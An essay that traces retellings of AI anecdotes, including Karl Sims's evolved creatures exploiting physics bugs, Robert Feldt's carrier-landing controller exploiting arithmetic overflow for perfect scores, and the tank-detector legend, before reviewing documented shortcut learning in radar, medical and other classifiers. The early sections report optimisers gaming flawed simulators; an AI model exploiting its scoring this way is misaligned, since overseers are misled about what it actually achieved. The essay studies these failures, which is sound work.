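Versions of the Sims story from before 2018 contain details that neither Sims nor the collection confirms. *The Power of Simulation*, a late-1990s essay by the literary scholar Hayles, describes creatures that exploited a bug in the conservation of momentum by growing paddle-like appendages and hitting themselves with them to move. Hayles follows this with Sims's warning about bugs, which makes his paper look like the source, but no such paddles appear in either of his 1994 papers.

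The detail may still be true. Hayles had watched Sims's videotape, and she credits a colleague, Nicholas Gessler, with many of the essay's ideas, so she could have got it from either. It also resembles the collision bug, in which creatures launched themselves by knocking two body parts together. Branwen's version changes the detail again, saying the creatures used the paddles "to paddle themselves at high velocity". Nothing can travel by hitting itself with a paddle, but paddling through water is ordinary swimming. Sims did evolve creatures that swam with flippers, so a reader who saw only Branwen's version could mistake legitimate swimming for an exploit.

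Hayles also misdescribes how Sims dealt with creatures falling onto the cube. She first says that he used a formula to set each creature's starting point by its height, and later that he limited how tall the creatures could get. Sims instead used a sloping plane, which let creatures grow to any height but put taller ones at a disadvantage at the start.

Branwen quotes Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, as saying that early walking machines that evolved on the Connection Machine "took advantage of an obscure round-off error in the floating-point unit". The floating-point unit is the part of a processor that does arithmetic with fractions. Hillis added that the programmers had not known about the error. His story is better than Sims's because the creatures in it exploit a flaw in the computer itself.

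Hillis was in a good position to hear about such an event, but he seems to be describing someone else's work. In a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he recalls evolving programs that sorted numbers very efficiently. He could read every line but could not explain how they worked. He does not mention walking machines there. It's also unclear from the sentence Branwen quotes whose walking machines they were.

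The creatures may well have been Sims's, since he evolved walking creatures on a Connection Machine at Hillis's company. If so, the story has probably changed. In 1994 Sims mentioned round-off errors as something that creatures would exploit, but he didn't say that any had done so. In the 2018 account, which he co-signed, the faults were in the method of integration and the collision code. Someone repeating the story could easily turn "integration error" into "round-off error", but they are different faults. An integration error comes from taking steps that are too long, and would occur even with perfect arithmetic. A round-off error occurs because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits.

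In the common 32-bit format, rounding changes a result by at most about six parts in a hundred million. Euler's method with ωΔt at 0.1 adds 1 percent to the energy at every step, more than 100,000 times as much. Rounding errors also tend to cancel, because some go up and others go down, so to exploit them a creature would need to find a motion in which nearly all of them went the same way. That is possible, and a hardware defect could make it easier, but the story needs better evidence than one sentence from someone who apparently did not do the experiment.

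Robert Feldt, another co-author of the 2018 collection, saw a case of faulty arithmetic first-hand. In 1997 he was evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that caught the plane. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but he had nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score.

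## The neural network said to have recognised the weather instead of tanks

Karl Sims and Robert Feldt could describe what their own programs had done, but nobody has come forward with a first-hand account of the tank-detecting network. Most people who tell the story heard it in a class or at a conference, or read it in a book that cites no source.

### The standard version and its variants

Later writers often quote a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, published in 2008. It adds precise details to the familiar story of tanks photographed under cloud and empty forest in sunshine. The researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on 50 of each. The Pentagon discovers the failure when it tries its own photographs on the network. Yudkowsky said that he had never tracked down a source and that the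 story might or might not be true.

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes more than 20 versions of the story, which have little in common beyond the tanks. The table below includes six of them. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) used the story in a philosophical argument about neural networks. Fraser told it on a web page in 1998, a lecturer used it in a computer science course at Rice in 2002, and Gordon Rugg included it in his textbook *Using Statistics* (2007). Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, told it in a 2011 Web of Stories video, *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. Blay Whitby retold it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012).

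| Version | Setting | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | The army, in the early days of neural networks | Woods with and without partly hidden tanks | Shadows (tanks on the sunny day) | More pictures of the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon, 1980s | Trees with and without hidden tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks on the cloudy day) | New photographs ordered by the Pentagon |
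| Rice lecture, 2002 | US military, Gulf War of 1991 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Crisp publicity shots versus blurry spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine versus grey winter days | A failed demonstration to the military |
| Minsky, 2011 | A US research institution | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Darker film, from a difference in developing | The researchers noticed within hours |
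| Whitby, 2012 | A research team, no date | An army range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning versus afternoon | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |

The story has more versions than the six rows show. In the version told by Hayles, the literary scholar who wrote about Sims's creatures, the network distinguishes real tanks from plywood ones. In other versions, the camera is on a satellite, or the network learns to recognise trees. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

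Versions of the story also disagree about the weather. The Dreyfus brothers say the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while Fraser and Yudkowsky say they were photographed under cloud. The story works equally well either way, so nothing in it helps a teller remember which is right, and nobody has had a record to check.

The usual ending is also less mysterious than tellers make it. Fraser writes that the network's answers on the new photographs were completely random and that for a long time nobody could work out why. If the Pentagon took 100 new photographs on a single sunny day, half of them with tanks, a network that equated sunshine with empty forest would answer "no tank" every time. It would get 50 right, the same as guessing, but anyone who looked at the individual answers would see that they were identical and soon suspect the light. The answers would look random only if the weather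 varied among the new photographs.

### Retellings that lost the doubt

Fraser warned that the story "might be apocryphal", but added that this didn't really matter because it illustrated the problem so well. Lakra, Prasad and Ramakrishna (2012) retell it in *The Future of Neural Networks* as an example of the costly mistakes that come from overconfidence in neural networks. They cite Fraser's page as their source, so a reader can see what they changed. They keep his camera-equipped tanks, mainframe and 200 photographs, but leave out his warning and move the tanks from the cloudy day to the sunny one.

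A textbook by Null and Lobur, *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* (2003), states flatly that the US military carried out the project. Their account closely resembles Fraser's, with the same 200 photographs, half of each kind set aside for testing, and the same suspicious Pentagon. Both versions end with the "proud owner" of a costly machine for telling sunshine from cloud, which is the military in Fraser's and the government in the textbook. Null and Lobur probably took the story from Fraser, or all three used the same source.

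Scientists in other fields copied the story too. Goodacre, Neal and Kell used it in a 1994 chemistry paper to show why training examples need careful selection, and credited the BBC television programme *Horizon*. Six years later, Hugh Cartwright used nearly the same words in a book on data analysis.

Many of the 20 printed versions add no independent evidence for the story, because their writers had read one another or had seen the same television programme.

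Henderson and Rothe (2017) were more careful in *Picasso*, where they quote Yudkowsky's version but say that it "may be apocryphal". They use it to explain why they built Picasso, a program that shows which parts of an image a classifier relies on. One of its methods covers the image a patch at a time and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. They tried this on a photograph of a tank with VGG16, a widely used image classifier. Covering the treads greatly reduced the classifier's confidence, while covering the sky made little difference.

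Henderson and Rothe ask whether Picasso could have helped the Army's researchers, but their test can't really answer the question, because VGG16 had not learned from photographs in which weather and tanks went together. A network that measured average brightness would also produce a flatter map. Hiding a patch that covers one percent of the image can change the average by at most one percent of the full brightness range, so no single patch would stand out. An experienced user might find such a flat map suspicious. Henderson and Rothe could have tested this without the legend by training a network on deliberately biased photographs.

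### The search for a source

Branwen began looking into the story because, if true, it would be a useful warning for people who work on AI safety. Several people searched for more than five years and found only authors who cited one another or nobody.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) described his own search for the story's origin in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). A commenter on the forum LessWrong had suggested that the story came from a set of military images collected at Fort Carson in November 1993. Kaufman ruled this out when he found the story in the Dreyfus article, which was published a year before the images were collected.

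In that article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the story to discuss what it means for a network to generalise, that is, to treat new examples of the same type in the same way. The designer has one definition of the type in mind, but the training examples may fit several others. When the network gives an unexpected answer, one could say either that it failed to generalise or that it had been using a different definition. They offered the tank network as an amusing case of "creative but unintelligent generalization", and concluded that a network would need the brain's size, architecture and even its socialisation to generalise as people do. The story doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because photographs of tanks in both kinds of weather would have removed the ambiguity without any socialisation.

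The article calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus told it again in almost the same words in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a book also dated 1992, but introduced it as one of the first applications of neural networks, without the word "legend". Kaufman takes this to mean that Dreyfus dropped the word, but Dreyfus may equally have added it to the article. The book is more cautious than the article on one point, saying that the network had "apparently" learned the difference between woods with and without shadows. A reader of the book would still think that the Army had done the experiment.

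These are the earliest printed versions anyone has found, but people were telling the story before then. Branwen found a similar version in an episode of the BBC documentary series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991. An anonymous reader told Branwen they had heard it from a lecturer in 1990. Dreyfus's book is a revision of a 1972 edition that does not include the story, which suggests that Dreyfus learned of it, or first saw a use for it, in the intervening twenty years.

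Kaufman thought the story was probably invented, for three reasons. Even the earliest sources called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he assumed the events would have been only five to ten years old by 1992. The story also appeals to listeners by letting them feel superior to the experts of the day, which made him suspicious of it. Finally, nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to correct the record.

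In October 2017 Kaufman added a correction after a commenter pointed him to a 1964 paper on detecting tanks. He accepted that people had been working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. That undermines his first reason, because a true story could easily have become a "legend" over thirty years. It also weakens his third, because many of the people who could have corrected the record would have been old or dead by the time the story became popular.

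### Fredkin's question

The best clue to the story's origin is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013. Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

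Fredkin had good reason to be at such a meeting, because in the early 1960s he ran Information International, a Los Angeles company that worked on digitising and processing images, partly for military customers.

His suspicion was also technically sound. The neural networks of the time, which researchers called perceptrons, were built from threshold units. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a fixed value:

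w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the brightness values of the points in the picture, w₁ to wₙ are their weights and θ (theta) is the threshold. If all the weights are equal, the sum measures the total light in the picture. A single unit could therefore separate bright pictures from dim ones perfectly, whereas recognising a tank in any position would take many units. If the pictures with tanks were brighter than those without, training could easily have found the simpler rule based on brightness.

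However, Fredkin did not say how the speaker replied to his remark, whether anyone checked it, or what happened to the network afterwards. Branwen argues that Fredkin would probably have heard if someone had proved him right, since the field was small and he knew many people in it, and that he would have mentioned it in the email. This is plausible, but it relies on what Fredkin left out of a short message he wrote fifty years later.

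The email is also less reliable because it was written so late. By 2013 the story had been in print for more than twenty years, and Fredkin already knew the story. He may have remembered asking about brightness and unconsciously filled in the sunny and cloudy days from the published version.

### The tank detector at Philco

The paper that Kaufman's commenter found was *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964), by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall of the electronics company Philco. They were trying to screen aerial photographs automatically for military targets, in a project for the US Army led by their colleague Thomas Harley.

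Nilsson gives the clearest account of what they did in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). Their photographs came from a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that had flown over Army tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York. The apparatus scanned a small section of film that might contain an M-48 tank, strengthened the edges in it and turned it into a grid of ones and zeros. The grid was 22 by 12 points in the first system and 32 by 32 in later ones.

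The system then worked in two stages:

- It divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks, each eight points by eight, and decided separately for each block whether it showed part of a tank.
- It counted how many of the 24 blocks had answered "tank" and used this score to judge the whole picture.

For the first stage, the researchers used 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without. Each block supplied 64 numbers, so they could treat each example as a point in 64-dimensional space and calculate the flat boundary that best separated the tanks from the empty terrain. With only 100 examples in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the two groups, even with random labels, so success on the training pictures would have meant very little.

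The researchers then tested the system on another 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without. For almost half of these pictures, all 24 blocks gave the right answer. Every picture with a tank scored at least 11 and no picture without one scored more than 7, so any cut-off between 7 and 11 would have classified all 100 correctly. Kanal and Randall wrote that the performance "exceeded all expectations". Nilsson points out that the task was rather easy, because the tanks were all in a standard position and already isolated in the frame.

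Up to this point, the story closely resembles the legend. The US Army sponsors a tank detector, and researchers prepare 100 pictures with tanks and 100 without. They train the system on half of each kind, and it classifies all the others correctly. But no source describes a second test by the Army, or any failure.

The system was also less like a learning machine than the one in the legend, because its makers calculated the weights from statistics instead of letting the machine adjust them by trial and error. According to Harley, an early version used electrical resistors as the weights and had no computer.

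In a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes, Kanal recalled that the work was so successful that the Army agency sponsoring it classified the final reports, although the project had not been secret before. The funding promised to his group then went to people working on an optical method. Harley told Nilsson that Philco's research laboratories had closed by 1966 and that the company transferred the group and told it to close out its projects. Both men wrote to Nilsson about the tank detector in July 2007, when the legend was already well known, and he reports no mention of a failure from either. They had an interest in remembering the project kindly, but Nilsson's account shows that at least some of the people involved were available to talk about it.

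### Would the Philco system have noticed the weather?

Branwen argues that this system could not have made the mistake in the story, because its makers had removed the overall brightness of the pictures. A 1962 report from the project discusses an operation called the Laplacian and notes that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In a simple form, the Laplacian replaces each point in a picture with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value:

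L = (above + below + left + right) − 4 × centre

If a point and three of its neighbours have brightness 50 and the fourth neighbour has 90, the result is 240 − 200 = 40. If the whole picture becomes 30 units brighter, the point and three neighbours are at 80 and the fourth is at 120, so the result is 360 − 320, which is again 40. The added brightness cancels because it appears four times in the sum and four times in the subtraction. A flat area always gives zero, however bright it is, so only edges and other sudden changes remain.

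This rules out the simplest version of Fredkin's suspicion if the final experiments used the operation in this form, though Branwen found the description in the 1964 paper hard to follow. Other versions remain possible, because sunshine also increases contrast. If every value in the example doubles, the result doubles too, from 40 to 80, so more points might cross whatever cut-off turned them into ones. Sunlight also casts shadows, the cue in the Dreyfus version, and an edge detector would preserve their sharp edges.

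The photographs give a better reason to doubt that weather misled the system. A U-2 flies far above ordinary clouds, so on an overcast day it would have photographed the tops of the clouds and no tanks. Both kinds of picture needed a clear view of the ground. Branwen suggests that the plane flew below any clouds, which is hard to reconcile with Nilsson's U-2, but either way the pictures would not have shown clouds.

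A difference in time of day or film processing is harder to exclude. Nilsson says that the pictures without tanks looked similar apart from the missing tank, but he does not say whether they came from the same flights and rolls of film as the pictures with tanks. If they did, the two groups shared the same lighting and film, so the system had no such difference to learn. The test scores do not show whether it learned one, because the test pictures probably came from the same source as the training pictures.

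### How a question could have become an event

Branwen combines Fredkin's email and the Philco work into a history of the legend in seven steps. Some have evidence behind them and others are guesses:

1. Kanal and Randall present their system, and Fredkin is in the audience. Their work is on record, and Fredkin recalled a talk of this kind, but the link between them is an inference.
2. Fredkin asks whether the network has only learned brightness. This rests on his email.
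3. The speakers cannot answer on the spot. This is conjecture.
4. Somebody repeats the question to others as though it were a finding. This is also conjecture.
5. The story spreads because nobody contradicts it. Kanal confirms that the Army classified the reports and that the work ended, but there is no evidence that anyone at Philco heard the rumour.
6. People add the missing details, such as how the researchers discovered the mistake. The surviving versions show that tellers did change details, but the written ones all date from the 1990s or later.
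7. A version reaches Dreyfus, who fixes it in print. The texts exist and later writers quote them, but nobody knows who told Dreyfus.

A reference in Nilsson provides some evidence for the first step. Kanal and Randall presented "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" at the Western Electronics Show and Convention in Los Angeles, held from 25 to 28 August 1964. The city matches Fredkin's account, and the date is about 49 years before his email. But other researchers also presented papers on pattern recognition there, and Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the meeting.

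Two of Fredkin's details fit Philco's work less well, though neither rules it out. He remembered a "random net", which describes perceptrons with randomly wired connections better than Philco's orderly blocks and calculated weights. He also described two pictures of the same field, one with tanks and one without, whereas Philco had 200 small images. Fredkin might have used "random net" loosely, and the speaker might have shown only two of the images as slides.

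If the talk was the one in August 1964, the third step becomes less likely, because the Philco group had by then known for two years that the Laplacian removed overall brightness, and a speaker could easily have said so. Branwen also suggests that Fredkin's question may have prompted the group to process its pictures in this way, but the 1962 report shows that the group had the idea well before that meeting. The speaker's answer might not have stopped the rumour, since people may remember a clever objection and forget the reply.

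The surviving details partly support the reconstruction but also complicate it. In both Fredkin's remark and the Dreyfus brothers' story, the pictures with tanks were taken on the sunny day, as one would expect if the remark was the story's origin. Philco's image counts also match the legend, but among the versions Branwen quotes, they first appear in Fraser's 1998 account. The 1992 texts mention only "a number of pictures". If the counts came from Philco, they must have reached Fraser by a route other than Dreyfus. The match may also be a coincidence, since anyone inventing an experiment might choose 100 pictures of each kind and keep half for testing.

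There is no written trace of the story between 1964 and 1990. The only evidence for those years is Brew's recollection of pigeons in 1984, which he reported 33 years later. Branwen's account of how the legend could have arisen is reasonable, and better than any rival so far, but its middle steps describe conversations that nobody recorded.

### Minsky's two stories

In his 2011 interview for Web of Stories, Minsky told two stories about perceptrons that had seemed remarkable but had succeeded by accident. In one, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one group had single whole notes in a bottom corner of each page, while the other usually had four quarter notes there. He told his friend, who went through the data and confirmed that the perceptron had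 used that corner alone to tell the groups apart.

He then said that a similar thing had happened at an American research institution, and told the tank story. In his version, the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light.

The Bach story is much better evidence. Minsky saw the data, found the cue himself and reported a check by the person who had built the machine. Minsky named no institution, researcher or date for the tank story, and he didn't claim to have been there or explain how he knew. A failing memory is unlikely to explain the difference, since he told both stories within three minutes.

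Even the Bach story depends on one man's memory of events from decades earlier. He didn't name the friend, and he first placed the notes in the lower left corner and then in the lower right. The friend's own account or the scores would help confirm the story. Still, a researcher could try to identify the friend, while no one has a specific person to look for in the tank story.

Minsky may have been passing on a version of Fredkin's remark. In his version the network's cue was overall brightness, with no clouds or shadows, which is closer to what Fredkin said he had suggested than most published versions are. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky was said to have told some form of the story in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, and to have said that the results were classified, which also fits Philco. But if Minsky had heard the rumour, he could have added the film processing himself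 as a sensible explanation for the difference in brightness.

### How far the verdict reaches

Branwen concludes that the event is "definitely not real as usually told". This is fair for the usual version. It includes precise numbers and a dramatic failure at the Pentagon, but nobody can name a person, laboratory or report involved. When an author cites a source, it leads only to another retelling.

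The contradictions between versions of the tank story show that the people telling it are not working from a record, but the event could still have happened. The CoastRunners incident certainly happened, and people still garbled it by turning the boat's targets into power-ups. With the boat, anyone can check the retellings against the original post.

Branwen also lists features that the story shares with urban legends. It is funny and has a moral, it involves a respected institution, and people usually hear it from someone who heard it from someone else. These features would help the story spread equally well whether it was true or false, so they don't show which it is.

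The missing source is stronger evidence against the story because so many people have looked for one. How much stronger depends on whether a real failure would have left a public record. Branwen thinks it probably would have, since after half a century the Army's reports should have led to further work or been declassified. Branwen adds that tanks do not seem to have been a major topic in early neural network research.

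Other evidence suggests that such work was more common than Branwen supposes. Nilsson names Lockheed, Douglas and General Dynamics among the aerospace companies with large research programmes in aerial reconnaissance and related problems. The CIA's *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which became public only in 2005, describes another project that tried to separate tanks from background in aerial images. The project's program started with all its weights at zero and adjusted them after each mistake until it had learned every example. In that respect it was closer to the network in the legend than Philco's system was.

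Much of this history is still becoming public. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, had to use declassified CIA documents to establish when American intelligence agencies began research on recognising features in satellite imagery. A failure in a secret project could easily have left no public trace, and real classifiers have made the same kind of mistake. So although the lack of a source makes the familiar story very unlikely, it doesn't show that no tank detector ever learned to measure the light.

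Branwen also says that the research behind the legend could not have had this fault, because the researchers had prepared their data properly. This assumes that the research was Philco's. If the speaker Fredkin heard in Los Angeles was describing a different project, Philco's precautions are not evidence about that project's network, and Fredkin's guess about it may have been correct.

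## Documented classifiers that relied on the background

The tank story is probably untrue, but researchers have found the mistake it describes in systems they could examine, and one of the best-documented cases also involves tanks.

### Radar images of military vehicles

MSTAR is a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the Soviet T-62 and T-72 tanks. American defence agencies released it in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into one detailed picture and works in any weather, day or night. A classifier can therefore use the ground around a tank in MSTAR to identify it, but not clouds or sunshine.

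In the standard test, a program learns from images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then identifies the same vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now score about 99 percent. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) credits Schumacher and two colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several methods owed their high scores to identical ground in the training and test images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the images of one vehicle type often had the same background. A program could then learn to recognise the patch of grass instead of the vehicle. Details of how the images were collected, which might explain the shared backgrounds, are not public.

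Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, identified one of the clues. They measured the contrast between vehicle and ground in decibels:

contrast = 20 log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle ÷ average brightness of ground)

The contrast between vehicle and ground differed between vehicle types but was similar in each type's training and test images, so it helped the networks identify the vehicle. Li and colleagues then varied the brightness of the ground at random, keeping the contrast for every type between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. The networks then relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture, which the change had left intact.

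To measure this reliance, Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The players here are three regions of the image: the ground (G), the vehicle (V) and its radar shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct answer when it sees only the regions in brackets and noise replaces the rest. The contribution of the ground is

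⅓[v(G) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket gives the gain from adding the ground to the regions already shown to the network, and the weights average these gains over the six possible orders of revealing the regions. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. The network with the 50 percent figure classified 98 percent of the test images correctly, although the vehicle itself contributed only 27 percent of the total.

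### What a network can do without the vehicle

Shaya ran a more direct test with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya cropped each MSTAR image to 128 by 128 pixels and blacked out the central 96 by 96, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. After training on these frames, the network identified the missing vehicle in 73.3 percent of the test images, compared with 10 percent by chance.

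The blacked-out square was the same size in every image, so the classifier could not use it to infer the vehicle's size. Shrinking the square to 64 by 64 pixels raised the score only to 74.9 percent, which suggests that the useful information was spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch scored 39.9 percent on a frame only eight pixels wide.

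A newer collection has the same problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced ATRNet-STAR, a set of drone radar images of 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of scene. They intended it to replace MSTAR, which they criticised for its "pseudo-correlation between target and background". When Shaya blacked out a square covering each vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, the network still identified 63.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. As a control, Shaya trained it on the position of the square alone, and it scored 5.2 percent.

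The cause is probably the way the standard test divides the images. It randomly assigns 70 percent to training and 30 percent to testing, but the collection includes many images of the same parked vehicle, taken from different angles and with different radar settings, so the same patch of ground can appear in both sets. Using five kinds of scene does little to guard against reliance on the background if the test images show places that also appear in the training images.

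Shaya's main results, in percent correct, were:

| Test | Full image | Vehicle only | Background only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1 | 98.5 | 73.3 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8 | 87.3 | 63.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 30.8 | 6.9 | 2.5 |

The "vehicle only" column shows the biggest difference from the tank story, in which the network learns nothing about tanks. The vehicle alone was enough for a high score on both standard tests. The researchers also found the flaw through controlled tests of a public benchmark rather than a failed demonstration at the Pentagon.

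A high score on the background alone shows only that the background contains information useful for classification, which a network that sees the whole image might ignore. Li's measurements and an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya reviews, provide evidence that networks do use it. Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier that had learned from complete MSTAR images. When they removed the ground from the test images, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27 percent).

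That result doesn't necessarily contradict Shaya's 98.5 percent for the vehicle alone, because Shaya's network was trained on images without a background, while Belloni's was trained with backgrounds and tested without them. Some of the drop in Belloni's experiment may also have come from the blank areas, which the classifier had never seen in training.

Researchers have long known about the flaw, but it still makes methods harder to compare. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, note that many teams crop out the ground, some down to 64 by 64 pixels, while others keep the full image. A method that keeps more of the ground may score higher without being better at recognising vehicles.

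### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has a harder test, in which a network trains on images taken on sandstone and bare soil and is tested on images from a city, a factory and a wood. In Shaya's experiment, accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the training scenes but 22.8 percent in the new scenes. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background was now causing errors.

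However, the background accounts for only a small part of the loss. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points between the old scenes and the new ones when the network was given full images, and still fell by 64 points, from 94.7 to 30.8 percent, when it was given the vehicle alone. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can hide parts of a vehicle or add reflections, so the vehicle itself looks different on radar.

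Shaya's test may understate the harm from the background because the "vehicle only" images also contained ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, and the box around a typical vehicle, at 45 by 45 pixels, filled less than a third of it. A tighter outline would give a better estimate.

Training on more radar images beforehand didn't solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2 percent on the MSTAR frames, six points more than ConvNeXt, but only 16.8 percent on full images of the new scenes. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent the texture of terrain during its earlier training, when it had to fill in hidden parts of radar images. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the comparison covers only one pretrained network and one way of training it.

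In another of Shaya's experiments, the network learned 30 vehicle types from both a shallow and a steep angle, and ten types from the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, it identified the ten correctly in 9.0 percent of images, compared with 22.4 percent when it had seen no vehicles from that angle in training. It labelled 89.5 percent of these images as one of the other 30 types. The steep angle had become a clue that the vehicle was one of those 30. A user would see the name of a familiar vehicle, with no sign that anything was wrong.

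### Bubbles in the alcohol

A first-hand account by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, is much closer to the tank story. He was training a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, which his team had sorted into boxes by class. The students he hired photographed them one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and their pattern differed from day to day.

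The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a picture of the parts of an image that influence the answer, revealed that it used the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich, who knew the tank story, was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

He advises randomising the order of the work even when one doesn't know what could go wrong. If the students had taken vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes and been almost useless for telling them apart. Random order would also have protected against unforeseen changes in the lighting or the camera.

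Dietterich's account gives no accuracy figures and depends on his memory. But it names the person responsible and explains how the pattern got into the data and how he discovered it, and no version of the tank story does all of that.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's own marks

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on other images from the same places and on images from Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH.

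AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same institutions, but 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

Much of the first score was available without looking at anyone's lungs. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. In the whole collection, 91.5 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9 percent of those without it came from the NIH. Counting ties as half, the program's AUC is the average of these two shares:

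(0.915 + 0.799) ÷ 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues tested a rule that predicted pneumonia in chest X-rays using only how common the disease was at the hospital each image came from. The rule achieved an AUC of 0.861 on their test images. A network trained to detect pneumonia could easily have learned it, because another network they trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each of two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

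The researchers tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in those rates. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a rate of 5 percent, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. This is strong evidence that unequal rates inflate the score on images from the institutions used for training. It is weaker evidence that they reduce accuracy elsewhere, because the Indiana collection included only 39 images with pneumonia.

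The network trained on both institutions had learned something about pneumonia, though its score of 0.931 made it look better than it was. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, and it did about as well in Indiana, at 0.815. Geirhos and colleagues later wrote that the network made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which Zech's figures don't support.

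Testing a network at another hospital would not reveal every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors have inserted to treat it. A network that relied on the tube might do well everywhere, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. This is shortcut learning without dataset bias, because the tube and the illness also occur together outside the dataset.

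Classifiers for COVID-19 had the same problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found high accuracy on images from sources used in training and poor accuracy on images from new sources. They attributed the difference to features such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position. A later paper on the same disease, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, says that developers still often test only on images from the source they trained on.

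### The husky, the wolf and the snow

Another popular example is a network that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. The network existed, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wrote in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They needed a classifier with a known fault to test LIME, their new method for explaining why a classifier gave a particular answer. They showed people the network's predictions, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. After seeing the explanations, almost everyone identified the snow as the cue, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially.

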